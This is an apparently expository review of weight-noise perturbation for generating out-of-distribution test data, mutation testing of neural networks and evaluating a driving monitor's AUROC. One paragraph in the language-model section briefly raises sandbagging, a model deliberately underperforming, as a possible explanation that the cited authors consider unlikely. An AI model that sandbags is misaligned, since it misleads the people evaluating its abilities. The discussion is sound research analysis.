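A solution exists only if $\Delta x$ lies in the column space of $W$, the set of outputs the original layer can produce. Suppose a layer has one input and two outputs, and both weights are 1, so its two outputs are always equal. If noise raises the second weight to 1.1, the noisy copy returns 2 and 2.2 at $x=2$, which the original layer can't return for any input.

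Even when a solution exists, it may be useless as a test input. If $f(x)=0.001x$ and noise adds 0.1 to the weight, the noisy copy's output at $x=1$ matches the original's output at $x=101$, which is out of range if $x$ is a pixel brightness between 0 and 1. A lane-keeping network takes thousands of pixels as input and has only one output, so some change in the pixels can usually reproduce a given small change in the steering angle. But the pixel change may look like static and may be different for every frame.

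Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, avoid the missing solutions by restricting the noise. They use the matrix form of multiplicative noise, for which

$$W(I+\alpha A)x=W\big((I+\alpha A)x\big).$$

The left side is a perturbed layer with an ordinary input, and the right side is the original layer with a transformed input. Here $\Delta=\alpha WA$, so $\Delta x$ always lies in the column space of $W$. The equivalence is exact for one layer, but the input is an image only in the first layer. In later layers, it is the previous layer's output.

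Extending the result through a whole network to the input image requires much stronger assumptions. Wang and colleagues assume ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative, and invertible square weight matrices. Real image networks usually have layers of different widths, so the second assumption rules most of them out. The proof moves the perturbation back one layer at a time using a first-order approximation, so the equivalence is only approximate. The proof also has a gap when some neurons are off. Multiplying by $A$ can give an off neuron a nonzero value from another neuron's output, but a small change to the earlier input would leave that neuron at zero.

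They also assume that the eigenvalues of $A$, its stretching factors, are positive, and use this to show that the transformed data has a different distribution. In the proof, they calculate $\log|I+\alpha A|$, where the bars denote the determinant, and call it a KL divergence. This figure is wrong because the calculation compares the two densities at different points. For a bell curve stretched to twice its width, it gives 0.69, while the true divergence is 0.32. The distribution does still change, but the new one may be only a slightly stretched version of the old one.

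The experiments used the simpler additive form $W+\alpha P$, which matches the multiplicative one only if $P=WA$ for some $A$. To train a better detector, the researchers perturbed the classifier's weights while it learned to be unconfident about existing stand-in OOD images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the detector trained without noise missed 45.7% of OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Random Gaussian noise during training reduced this to 32.8%, and noise chosen to make the task as hard as possible reduced it to 25.4%. Weight noise can therefore add useful variety to training, but these results do not show that each perturbed copy of the model corresponds to a realistic new image.

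In *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023) study how to keep a classifier fair to different groups when its data changes. They make a broader claim about a weaker kind of equivalence. They argue that for any change in the data, some change in the weights would produce the same average loss on the original data. The proof assumes a small shift and a smooth loss, and uses first-order approximations for both changes. Matching the average loss is then one equation with as many unknowns as there are weights, so it has a solution whenever the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights isn't zero.

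Two models with the same average loss can behave differently. Snow might raise the loss on one frame from 0 to 2 and leave another at 0, while a change in the weights raises both to 1. The average loss is 1 in both cases, but the loss on each frame differs between them. The gradient condition is also least likely to hold for the well-trained models that engineers want to test. Jiang and colleagues remark that models which are not well trained satisfy it easily. At a strict local minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero and every small change in the weights raises the loss, so none can match a change in the data that lowers it.

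The result also can't be used directly to generate tests, because it starts from a change in the data and finds a change in the weights. An engineer with a perturbed copy of the model would need to start from the weights and find realistic data, and neither paper shows how to do that for ordinary random noise.

### Noise that destroys a small classifier

Singh and Mishra trained a small classifier with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every weight reduced its accuracy from about 98% to about 10%, roughly what guessing among ten digits would achieve.

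A rough calculation makes this unsurprising. Each neuron in the last layer adds up 1,024 inputs. If those inputs have a typical size of 1, noise of strength $\sigma$ in the weights adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1024}=32\sigma$ to the sum. Designers commonly initialize the weights of such a layer to a typical size of around $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or 0.03, so that the sum has a typical size of about 1. With $\sigma=1$, the noise in the sum is then about 32 times as large as the signal, in this layer alone.

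With much weaker noise, written as $\mathcal N(0,0.01)$, the classifier kept its accuracy. It is unclear from the notation whether the standard deviation was 0.01 or 0.1. However, at that noise level, disagreement between the perturbed copies was a poor sign of unfamiliar input. With pictures of clothing as the OOD data, the false-positive rate was about 55% at a true-positive rate of 95%.

Their own method learns a separate noise scale for each weight. Training keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts the scales with the cost

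$$E[-\log P(D\mid\theta')]+\pi_1s^2-\pi_2\log\sigma.$$

The first term keeps the copies accurate on the familiar data $D$. The second penalises disagreement among the copies, which $s^2$ measures as the variance of their class probabilities. The third stops the noise from shrinking to zero, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ set the balance among the three terms. With learned scales, the digit classifier's accuracy was 98.49%, compared with 98.53% before, and its false-positive rate fell to 12.46%. An ensemble of two separately trained networks had a false-positive rate of 36.86%.

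The advantage varied with the data. On a deeper network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the rate was 64% when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100. On the same network, the ensemble did slightly better with images of handwritten digits, at 44% compared with 48%.

Singh and Mishra conclude that choosing the noise strength by hand is nearly impossible in complex networks. But their example covers only two strengths, so a value between them, or noise scaled to each layer, might still work. The example does show that a noisy copy can keep its accuracy without reacting differently to unfamiliar input.

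### Noise that improves a large language model

Large pretrained models can respond to noise quite differently. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise to Qwen2.5 language models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. With $\sigma=0.005$, the noise has a length of about 112 in the smallest model and 894 in the largest. They define the density of improved copies as

$$\delta(m)=P\big[s(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big],$$

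where $s$ is the score on a task and $m$ is the required improvement.

One study compared 500 noise-perturbed copies of each model with the original. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

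Matching or beating the original is an easy test to pass. If noise made each copy slightly better or worse with equal probability, at least half would pass. Much of the rise to 64% could therefore come from larger models tolerating this noise better. But the share of copies that improved by a fixed margin, such as five percentage points, also rose with model size, and greater tolerance alone wouldn't explain that.

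The improved copies were mostly specialists, and copies that did well on one task often did badly on another. Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks covering mathematics, programming, stories and chemistry, and calculated one minus the average correlation between the rankings. This value is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if a copy's rank on one task doesn't help predict its rank on another. The value was higher for larger models.

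Adding noise to a model's weights can raise its expected loss on a task even though half the noisy copies do better on that task. Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and is trained equally on two tasks with losses $(w-1)^2$ and $(w+1)^2$. Training puts the weight at 0, where the average loss is lowest. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ raises the expected loss on the first task from 1 to 1.01, as the Hessian formula predicts. But half the noisy copies have a positive weight, and nearly all of those do better on the first task and worse on the second.

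Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It generates up to 5,000 perturbed copies of a model, with $\sigma$ between 0.001 and 0.003, and scores each on about 200 training examples. The best 50 vote on the answers to new questions. This raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1%, which is the score of the combined vote, not of a single copy. Voting contributes a lot to such gains, and it also improved models that the researchers had trained in standard ways.

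Some of the improvement was also superficial. In a separate analysis of the same model with a strict answer checker, the method gained 19.0 percentage points on problems that the original had solved but answered in the wrong format, gained 12.3 points on problems the original had got wrong, and lost 0.7 points on problems it had got right. About three fifths of the gross gain came from formatting.

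Another possible explanation is sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability and noise disrupts whatever holds it back. Gan and Isola think this is unlikely, because the method also improved OLMo3-7B, a base model whose public training data and methods show no deliberate sandbagging. Noise could still be disrupting simpler obstacles, such as the bad formatting their own analysis found.

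### New behaviour or old behaviour?

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative about generating unfamiliar data. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue one-dimensional signals, then made 1,000 copies, adding noise to the weights with $\sigma=0.002$, and gave each copy the start of a straight line. Copies of a network trained on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes continued the line in many ways, which resembled the kinds of signals in the training data. If the network was trained only on lines, its copies' continuations hardly differed. Small noise had almost no visible effect on the output of an untrained network.

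The variety among the copies seems to have come from the variety in the training data. A copy that wrongly continues a line as a wave is still producing a shape from that data. If a network trained on many driving styles behaves the same way, its perturbed copies may switch between those styles instead of driving in a new one.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer a related explanation for why the language models improved. They argue that a pretrained model already has most of the abilities that later training seems to add, and needs only a push to use them. To test this, they added one learned vector to each layer's activations, the same for every input. Over 17 tasks and 18 models, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common retraining method that can change the activations differently for each input, reached 74.5%.

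They then repeated the random search with 300 copies of each model, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of problems, and tested those on another. On GSM8K, 12 of the 18 models had at least one copy that still improved. On average, only 20% of the selected copies did, so many had probably scored well on the first set by luck. That 20% isn't directly comparable with Gan and Isola's 64%, which applies to a single model larger than any Gröger and colleagues tested.

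The search did worse on nine specific behaviours, such as answering in a given language or applying a letter cipher. It found improved copies for any of them in only eight models. Gröger and colleagues had measured how far they could scale or rotate each learned push before it lost half its effect, and called that range a region. The search never succeeded in the quarter of cases with the narrowest regions, and it succeeded in 17% of the quarter with the widest.

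They conclude that random noise sometimes lands in a wide region by chance. The pattern supports this, but the mechanism can't be that simple. On average, a learned push lost half its effect after a rotation of about 50 degrees, while random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. A LoRA with random weights pushed the activations in a direction about 86 degrees from the learned one. A random copy therefore probably receives only a small part of the right push, which may be enough because the search counts any improvement.

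Weight noise thus doesn't guarantee that a model's outputs will be worse or that they will be new, so an engineer who wants OOD data has to measure both. A noisy digit classifier that labels every image "3" is about 10% accurate, but "3" is a label from its training data. A noisy copy of a driving model can finish every lap and still take a bend in a way that no training lap contains. The task score would drop only for the classifier, so the engineer also needs to compare each copy's outputs, and the states they lead to, with the training data.

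## How are perturbed copies used to make test cases?

A noisy copy of a trained model can drive a car in a simulator, generate altered images, or serve as a deliberately broken stand-in for the model under test. The correct label for the resulting data differs in each case.

| Use of the copy | What the engineer records | What can be labelled OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed policy | The states and camera frames that the copy reaches | The rollout as a whole, because a different policy produced it. A single frame only if it differs measurably from the training frames |
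| Perturbed generative model | The images or other samples it generates | The set of samples, if it differs from what the unperturbed generator produces |
| Faulty copy of the model under test | The copy's outputs on ordinary inputs | Nothing, as long as the inputs are ordinary. The correct label is "faulty model" |

A perturbed copy of a driving policy may still steer normally on every straight stretch of road, so labelling all its frames OOD would unfairly lower a good detector's AUROC. The copy's bad steering can also carry the car to the edge of the road, where the inputs themselves become OOD.

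### Why the noise should last for a whole rollout

Let $y_t$ be the car's distance from the lane centre, and let $\kappa_t$ be how far a bend would carry it outwards in one step if it did not steer. A policy corrects half of its offset at each step and also steers against the bend with a weight $w$:

$$u_t=-0.5\,y_t-w\kappa_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+u_t+\kappa_t=0.5\,y_t+(1-w)\kappa_t.$$

The trained policy has $w=1$ and stays in the centre. Suppose noise lowers the weight to 0.6 in a copy. On a straight, $\kappa_t=0$ and the copy drives exactly like the original. On a bend with $\kappa_t=0.5$ metres, it settles 0.4 metres from the centre every time it reaches that bend.

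Suppose the engineer instead leaves the weights unchanged and adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres to every action. The errors mostly cancel, so over a bend of 20 steps the car's average offset has a standard deviation of only about 0.09 metres, compared with an average offset of 0.38 metres for the perturbed copy. The action noise also disturbs the car as much on straights as on bends. Autocorrelated action noise can hold the car to one side for longer, but the timing doesn't depend on the road.

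This use of weight noise comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent must try unusual behaviour to find out what earns a reward. In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017), Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues applied weight noise to deep networks, drawing the noise at the start of each episode and keeping it fixed until the end. They credit the idea to a 2008 paper by Rückstieß, Felder and Schmidhuber, who used much smaller policies.

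They also chose the noise scale $\sigma$ by its effect on the actions. If the copy's actions differed from the original's by less than a target amount, they multiplied $\sigma$ by a constant slightly above 1, and otherwise they divided $\sigma$ by the same constant. An engineer could use the same rule to make test drivers whose actions differ from the original's by a chosen amount, such as two degrees of steering on average. The rule doesn't control how far the car ends up from familiar positions, since a small steady error can take it further than a large alternating one.

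The results suggest that perturbed policies reach states that action noise misses. On a simulated running robot, agents that explored with action noise learned to flip onto their backs and wriggle forward. Agents with weight noise started the same way but found a better gait. Plappert and colleagues also ran five tasks in which rewards were rare. In two of them, swinging up a pole and driving a weak car up a hill, only agents with weight noise succeeded, and agents with other kinds of noise never reached a rewarded state. No method solved two of the other tasks. On most tasks with frequent rewards, the type of noise made little difference. These experiments measured reward, not unfamiliarity, so they don't show what share of the new states would be OOD for a given model.

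Another of their tests shows which mistakes weight noise tends to produce. An agent stood near the left end of a chain of positions, and the large reward was at the far right. If the agent moved at random, the chance of going right ten times in a row was 1 in 1,024. A copy whose noise favoured "right" in every position went straight there. Weight noise did very well on this task, but the researchers warn that it would probably do worse if the agent needed a different action in each position. For test generation, weight noise is therefore better at producing a car that always turns in too late than one that makes a particular sequence of unrelated errors. Perturbed game-playing agents could also get stuck, so the researchers had them act at random 1% of the time.

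### Noisy generators and unfinished ones

There seems to be little direct evidence on using weight noise in image and video generators to make test data. The closest result is Gan and Isola's experiment with one-dimensional signals, in which the noisy copies mostly switched between kinds of signal from the training data. A noisy image generator might likewise produce mostly the kinds of images in its training data.

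Researchers have more often used generators whose training was incomplete. In 2022, one group stopped training a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, early enough that its images were close to normal but slightly wrong. ALGAN, also from 2022, used samples from early in the training of a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained to produce fakes that fool a second network trained to detect them. Both methods used the generated samples as artificial anomalies for anomaly detection.

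The weights of an unfinished checkpoint differ from the finished ones by the training updates still to come, which depend on the data, whereas the noise added to a perturbed copy is random and unrelated to the data. An early checkpoint may get an object's overall shape right but its details wrong because it hasn't learned them yet, while weight noise may damage both coarse and fine features. Results for one method may therefore not hold for the other.

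Either kind of generator needs a control, which is a set of samples from the unperturbed generator. Even a well-trained generator leaves small traces in its images, and a detector may respond to those traces. If a detector separates the perturbed generator's samples from real photographs with an AUROC of 0.90, but does the same for the unperturbed generator's samples with an AUROC of 0.88, the weight noise has contributed very little to the first score.

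### Gaussian fuzzing: the copy as the fault

Software engineers have long checked how good their tests are by deliberately breaking a program, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, and seeing whether any test fails. This is called mutation testing, and each broken version is a mutant. If many mutants pass every test, the tests are weak. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) adapted the method to neural networks in *DeepMutation*. They made some mutants by altering the training data or training program and retraining, and others by altering the trained network directly, which is much faster.

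One of their eight ways of altering a trained network is Gaussian fuzzing, which replaces a weight $w$ with a random value from a normal distribution with mean $w$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They changed a random 1% of the weights in their experiments. By the variance formula for small noise, this gives an output variance about 1% as large as changing all the weights would, so the typical change in the output is about a tenth as large. They also discarded any mutant that misclassified more than 20% of the test inputs that the original network had classified correctly.

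A test input "kills" a class of a mutant if the original model correctly labels the input as that class and the mutant does not. The mutation score is the share of all mutant-class pairs that the test set kills. For example, if a set of digit images kills an average of four of the ten digit classes per mutant, its score is 0.4.

To check the method, Ma and colleagues compared test sets of equal size, one spread evenly over the classes and one drawn mostly from a single class. The even set always had the higher score, as it should, but the difference in the mutants' average error rate was sometimes slight. Using 1,000 test images, mutants made from finished networks had average error rates of 4.38% on the even set and 4.06% on the uneven set for one digit classifier, and 11.48% and 9.00% for a classifier of small photographs.

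The inputs most likely to kill a mutant are those near the original's decision boundary, such as a sloppy 4 that could be a 9. These can be ordinary members of the training distribution. A high mutation score therefore means that a test set contains difficult cases and covers the classes well, but it isn't evidence that the set contains unfamiliar inputs. Ma and colleagues state that their mutants are not meant to imitate human mistakes.

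### How stable and sensitive are noisy mutants?

The same kind of random change can affect some networks much more than others. In *MUFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) measured this for DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation. For each task, they used the default setting to make 20 fuzzed copies of one trained network, then counted the training inputs that some copies got right and others got wrong. These made up 0.28% of the inputs for handwritten digits, 8.6% for recognising speakers, 33% for steering a simulated car and 71% for estimating the direction of a person's gaze.

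DeepMutation++ uses a different formula from the original tool:

$$w'=\mathrm{clip}\big(w(1+\varepsilon)\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where clipping forces the result to lie between −1 and 1. Kim and colleagues point out two problems. If $\varepsilon$ is below −1, the weight changes sign, which can have a drastic effect. This happens to about 2% of the selected weights at $\sigma=0.5$ and 16% at $\sigma=1$. Clipping, meanwhile, may limit the changes so much that the mutant behaves like the original. It can also have the opposite effect on a large weight, since a weight of 3 becomes 1 however small the noise is.

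The MuFF tool shrinks weights instead of adding noise to them. It multiplies selected weights by $1-\lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so that no weight changes sign or grows. One version selects weights anywhere in the network, and another selects whole neurons and shrinks their outgoing weights. MuFF then uses binary search to look for the smallest change that still lowers performance by a statistically significant amount.

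MuFF counts a mutant as stable if the relative standard error of its average performance is below 5%. With $n$ copies, this error is the standard deviation divided by the product of $\sqrt n$ and the mean. A mutant with 20 copies can therefore pass with a standard deviation of up to about 22% of the mean, which is almost 18 percentage points if the average accuracy is 80%. The criterion only measures how precisely the average is known, so an engineer who plans to use a single copy still has to test that copy.

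Kim and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which shows whether a mutant distinguishes a strong test set from a weak one:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{score of strong set}-\text{score of weak set}}{\text{score of strong set}}.$$

For classifiers, the weak set contained only inputs that the original model labelled with high confidence. If the strong set scores 0.8 and the weak set 0.2, the sensitivity is 75%. The table gives the results, including those for Gaussian fuzzing with the same binary search. The DeepCrime tool introduces realistic mistakes into the data or training program and then retrains the network.

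| Task | Gaussian fuzzing | MuFF, weights | MuFF, neurons | DeepCrime, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Speaker recognition | 26% | 83% | 100% | 47% |
| Gaze direction | 1% | 19% | 39% | 26% |
| Simulated driving | 40% | 78% | 100% | 50% |

Fuzzing was by far the most sensitive of DeepMutation++'s methods on the digit and speaker tasks, but it was far behind MuFF on three of the four tasks. On the driving task, it needed an average of 84 copies for a stable estimate, compared with 21 to 29 for MuFF. The perfect scores call for some caution, because Kim and colleagues assign 100% whenever the search finds usable mutants with the strong set and none with the weak set. In preliminary tests on gaze and driving, this sometimes happened because no candidate was stable.

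MuFF took an average of 339 seconds to make a mutant, compared with 23 for DeepMutation++ and 20,545 for DeepCrime, which retrains the network. Sensitivity shows that a mutant is hard to expose with easy inputs, but not that it behaves like a network with a real fault.

### Do the mutants resemble real faults?

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared mutants with 86 real faults from public collections of mistakes in training data and code. Each fault had a faulty version and a corrected one. They made mutants from the corrected version with DeepCrime and with DeepMutation++, then checked whether the same test inputs exposed the mutant and the real fault.

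They trained each network five times and calculated the share of those runs in which each test input exposed the problem. Let $m_i$ be this share for the mutant on input $i$, and $f_i$ the share for the real fault. Their two measures are

$$\text{coupling}=\frac{\sum_i\min(m_i,f_i)}{\sum_i m_i},\qquad \text{overlap}=\frac{\sum_i\min(m_i,f_i)}{\sum_i\max(m_i,f_i)}.$$

Suppose three inputs expose the mutant in 80%, 20% and 0% of runs, and the real fault in 40%, 60% and 100%. The smaller values for each input add up to 0.6. Coupling divides this by the mutant's total, 1.0, to give 0.6. Overlap divides it by the sum of the larger values, 2.4, to give 0.25. Coupling can be high even if the mutant reproduces only a small part of the real fault, because inputs that expose only the real fault lower overlap but not coupling.

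Retrained mutants were more realistic on both measures, with the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64. Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in favour of retraining, which inflates these counts somewhat, but significance tests that compared the medians directly also favoured retraining. Gaussian fuzzing had a median coupling close to that of the worst retraining methods and did better than removing, adding or duplicating whole layers.

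Retraining did not produce close imitations either. Its best methods had a median coupling of about 0.6 and a median overlap of about 0.25. For methods that alter a finished network, including fuzzing, the median overlap was below 0.20. Part of the gap may arise because DeepMutation++ kept only mutants above a quality threshold of 0.9. If that means a mutant can fail on at most a tenth of the inputs, and a real fault causes failures on half of them, their overlap can't exceed 0.2, even if the real fault affects every input the mutant fails on.

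The comparison did not include MuFF, so nobody knows whether its greater sensitivity comes with greater realism. All the real faults also arose before or during training. Weight noise may better imitate damage that occurs after training, such as errors in the memory that stores the weights. The evidence favors retraining for imitating a developer's mistakes, if the engineer has the resources for it.

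### Driving tests with bad weather and faulty models

The driving study by Grewal and colleagues used both unfamiliar weather and faulty models, which makes it possible to compare them. The recordings came from earlier work and contained 265 failures in more than 70 simulations:

- Extreme conditions: 21 laps with darkness, rain, snow, fog, or a day-night cycle combined with one kind of weather.
- Moderate conditions: ten laps each of rain, fog and snow, without the strong changes in light.
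- Mutants: faulty driving models on a sunny track, which occasionally left the road.

The mutants were almost certainly retrained networks rather than noise-perturbed copies, because Grewal and colleagues cite DeepCrime as their source and attribute the failures to inadequate training. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about weight noise.

They compared deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout with SelfOracle and with ThirdEye, a detector that examines which parts of the frame influenced the steering network. Each detector had to raise an alarm in a one-second window before the car left the road. The table gives averages over windows one, two and three seconds ahead. Each cell contains the percentage of failures caught, the percentage of alarms that were correct, and the F3 score.

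| Detector | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 96 / 22 / 71 | 83 / 26 / 67 | 95 / 63 / 90 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100 / 42 / 87 | 89 / 91 / 89 | 92 / 100 / 93 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100 / 42 / 87 | 92 / 96 / 93 | 95 / 100 / 95 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 90 / 91 / 90 | 93 / 98 / 93 |
| SelfOracle | 95 / 72 / 92 | 84 / 44 / 76 | 57 / 65 / 57 |
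| ThirdEye | 94 / 19 / 66 | 75 / 12 / 47 | 95 / 43 / 84 |

According to the paper's abstract, ensembles caught most failures "without any false alarms". That holds for the ensemble of 50 in extreme weather, but 58% of the smaller ensembles' alarms there were false, and they had a lower F3 score than SelfOracle. The researchers still recommend the smaller ensembles for practical use because five networks needed 2.5 milliseconds per image and fifty needed 17.7.

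These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers tried 63 dropout configurations and 30 ensembles, then reported the best three of each, using the alarm threshold that worked best for each on the same recordings. The paper is also unclear about where false alarms were counted, mentioning normal laps in one place and abnormal conditions in another.

Grewal and colleagues describe a setup in which the mutants only did the driving, and newly trained, reliable networks then processed the recorded frames to produce the uncertainty scores. A high score therefore means that the reliable networks disagreed about the frames from the mutant's camera, not that the mutant was uncertain about its own steering. In effect, the mutants were a source of unusual positions, like a perturbed policy.

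SelfOracle's results fit this reading. It caught 82% of the mutants' failures in the last second but only 41% in the window three seconds ahead, when the car was presumably still in a fairly normal position on a sunny road. In extreme weather, where the whole image looks different long before the car leaves the road, it caught 89% at three seconds. To test whether a faulty model's own uncertainty reveals the fault, an engineer would need to build the ensemble or dropout estimate from the faulty model itself.

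### Weaker agents as guides to rare failures

Imperfect copies can also show where a good model is likely to fail. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied agents that failed too rarely for ordinary testing to find the failures reliably. One agent controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, and in the median case it fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the roughly 300,000 used to train the agent.

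Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often than the final one. Uesato and colleagues used the records of those falls to train a failure predictor, a network that estimates the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. If training included random exploration, the predictor also received the amount of randomness. To test the final agent, they drew many ordinary starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

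This took a median of 33 episodes for the humanoid, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. For an agent that drove on randomly generated race tracks, it took 5 episodes instead of about 1,000. Including the time needed to train the predictor, the search was 61 times faster than random testing for the humanoid and 27 times faster for the car.

Such a search would overstate the failure rate, but the researchers could correct for this. They accepted each ordinary starting condition $x$ with probability $f(x)^\alpha$, where $f$ is the predicted risk and $\alpha$ is a setting, and gave each failure a weight:

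$$\hat p=\frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t}{f(x_t)^\alpha}.$$

Here $C_t$ is 1 if the agent failed in test $t$ and 0 otherwise, $T$ is the number of tests, and $Z$ is the average of $f^\alpha$ over ordinary conditions. Suppose 2% of tracks have a sharp bend and are accepted with probability 0.5, and the rest are accepted with probability 0.01. Then $Z$ is 0.0198, and tracks with sharp bends make up about half of the tests, 25 times their normal share. A failure on one of these tracks counts as $0.0198/0.5$, or about 1/25, of a failure, and a failure on any other track counts as 1.98 failures.

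This method needed 750 runs for the car instead of 11,000, and 15,000 for the humanoid instead of 510,000, to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. If the predictor assigns a low risk to dangerous conditions, the estimate will usually be too low until a rare failure occurs under those conditions and receives a very large weight.

The starting conditions all came from the ordinary distribution, so these failures were rare but not OOD. The method also depends on the weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues used earlier checkpoints and exploration noise, but noise-perturbed copies could in principle serve as the weaker agents, with noise scale replacing training stage. The engineer would train the predictor on copies with strong, medium and weak noise, then use it to choose tests for the original. This would work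 only if the noise made the original's existing weaknesses worse. If it mostly created new ones, the engineer would end up choosing tests that only the copies fail.

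## How should generated data be used to test a detector?

Suppose an engineer has built a monitor for the lane-keeping network. The monitor scores every camera frame, for example by the disagreement among five separately trained networks, and should raise an alarm when the car is in a situation unlike the sunny training laps. The engineer wants to test it in a rendered simulator, using random steering, altered conditions and noisy copies of the network.

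If a noisy copy steers off the road, the copy has failed, not the network that the monitor protects. A noisy copy or random steering signal should therefore drive for only the first ten seconds. The original network then takes over from wherever the car is, and if the car leaves the road in the next ten seconds, that counts as the original network's failure. In an altered simulator, the original network drives throughout and the change begins at a random moment. The rollout's score is the highest frame score in the three seconds after the takeover or the change, excluding frames after the car leaves the road.

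The severities below are examples.

| Generator | Severity levels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly varying random steering | Standard deviation of 2, 5 or 10 degrees | Development |
| Fog | Visibility of 200, 100 or 50 metres | Development |
| Less tyre grip | 10%, 25% or 50% less | Development |
| Noisy copies of the network | Average steering change of 1, 2 or 4 degrees | Final test |

Each severity should have its own AUROC, because a pooled figure depends on how many severe cases the test contains. The clean scores should come from the same moments of the lap, as in matched-time scoring. It also helps to run the procedure at severity zero, with normal driving before the takeover. If the AUROC is then well above 0.5, the monitor is responding to the procedure itself, perhaps to a jolt at the takeover.

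The engineer needs about 600 clean rollouts, half to set the alarm threshold and half to measure false alarms at the end. The engineer should put each rollout entirely in either the development set or the final test set, because frames a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical. A faulty rollout should go in the same set as the clean rollout with the same random seed, and all rollouts from one noise-perturbed model should also stay together.

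### Keeping one generator back

New rollouts from a familiar generator are still an easy test, because the engineer may have tuned the monitor to that generator's peculiarities. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured this effect on images. They trained a network to separate one data set from a second, which served as outliers, and it did so almost perfectly. When they replaced the outliers with a third data set that the network had never seen, average accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. The methods with the most freedom to fit the outliers used in development generally lost the most accuracy. The networks are old, but newer ones can overfit in the same way.

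In the lane-keeping test, the noisy copies are the generator held back for testing. They may not differ much from random steering, though, since both leave the car off-centre or at an odd angle. Holding back fog would be a harder test for a monitor developed on unusual positions. The engineer can hold back each generator in turn, as Shafaei and colleagues did with their data sets, but must choose all the settings from scratch each time.

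### Separate labels for novelty and failure

Each rollout needs one label for whether the situation was unfamiliar and another for whether the original network then left the road. Suppose the final test uses 200 noisy copies at medium severity, with one rollout each, and gives these results:

| Position at the takeover | Network stays on the road | Network leaves the road |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 56 alarms in 70 rollouts | 48 alarms in 50 rollouts |
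| Familiar | 2 alarms in 76 rollouts | 1 alarm in 4 rollouts |

The monitor flags 87% of the unfamiliar positions and 4% of the familiar ones, which makes it a good novelty detector. It also flags 91% of the failures, but it flags 40% of the successes too, which is far too many false alarms for a failure predictor. An engineer with only one set of labels would see only one of these results.

### What wrong labels cost

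In this example, 80 of the 200 noisy copies left the car in a familiar position, so an engineer who labelled every rollout by a noisy copy as OOD would mislabel 40% of them.

Let $A$ be the monitor's true AUROC and $c$ the share of supposed OOD cases whose scores have the same distribution as clean ones. A random supposed OOD case is really OOD with probability $1-c$, and it then outscores a random clean case with probability $A$. Otherwise the comparison is between two clean cases, and each is equally likely to score higher. The observed AUROC is therefore

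$$A_{\text{obs}}=(1-c)A+\frac c2.$$

With $A=0.95$ and $c=0.4$, it is 0.77, so a very good monitor would look mediocre. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general formula that also allows for OOD cases among the supposedly clean ones.

It is possible to undo the error if $c$ is known. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive a correction that in this case becomes

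$$A=\frac{A_{\text{obs}}-c/2}{1-c}.$$

But a rough estimate of $c$ gives a very rough correction. If the engineer checks 50 random rollouts and finds 20 familiar ones, a 95% confidence interval for $c$ runs from about 26% to 54%. The corrected AUROC is 0.86 at the lower end, and when $c$ is above 46% it exceeds 1, which is impossible. If there are only a few hundred rollouts, it is better to check them all and fix any wrong labels.

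Under this formula, wrong labels shrink the differences between detectors but do not change their order. But the order can change if the mislabelled cases don't score like clean ones. Suppose a second monitor has a true AUROC of 0.85 but reacts to harmless wobbling of the car, so that the mislabelled rollouts score higher than clean ones 80% of the time. Its observed AUROC is $0.6\times0.85+0.4\times0.8=0.83$, which is higher than the better monitor's 0.77.

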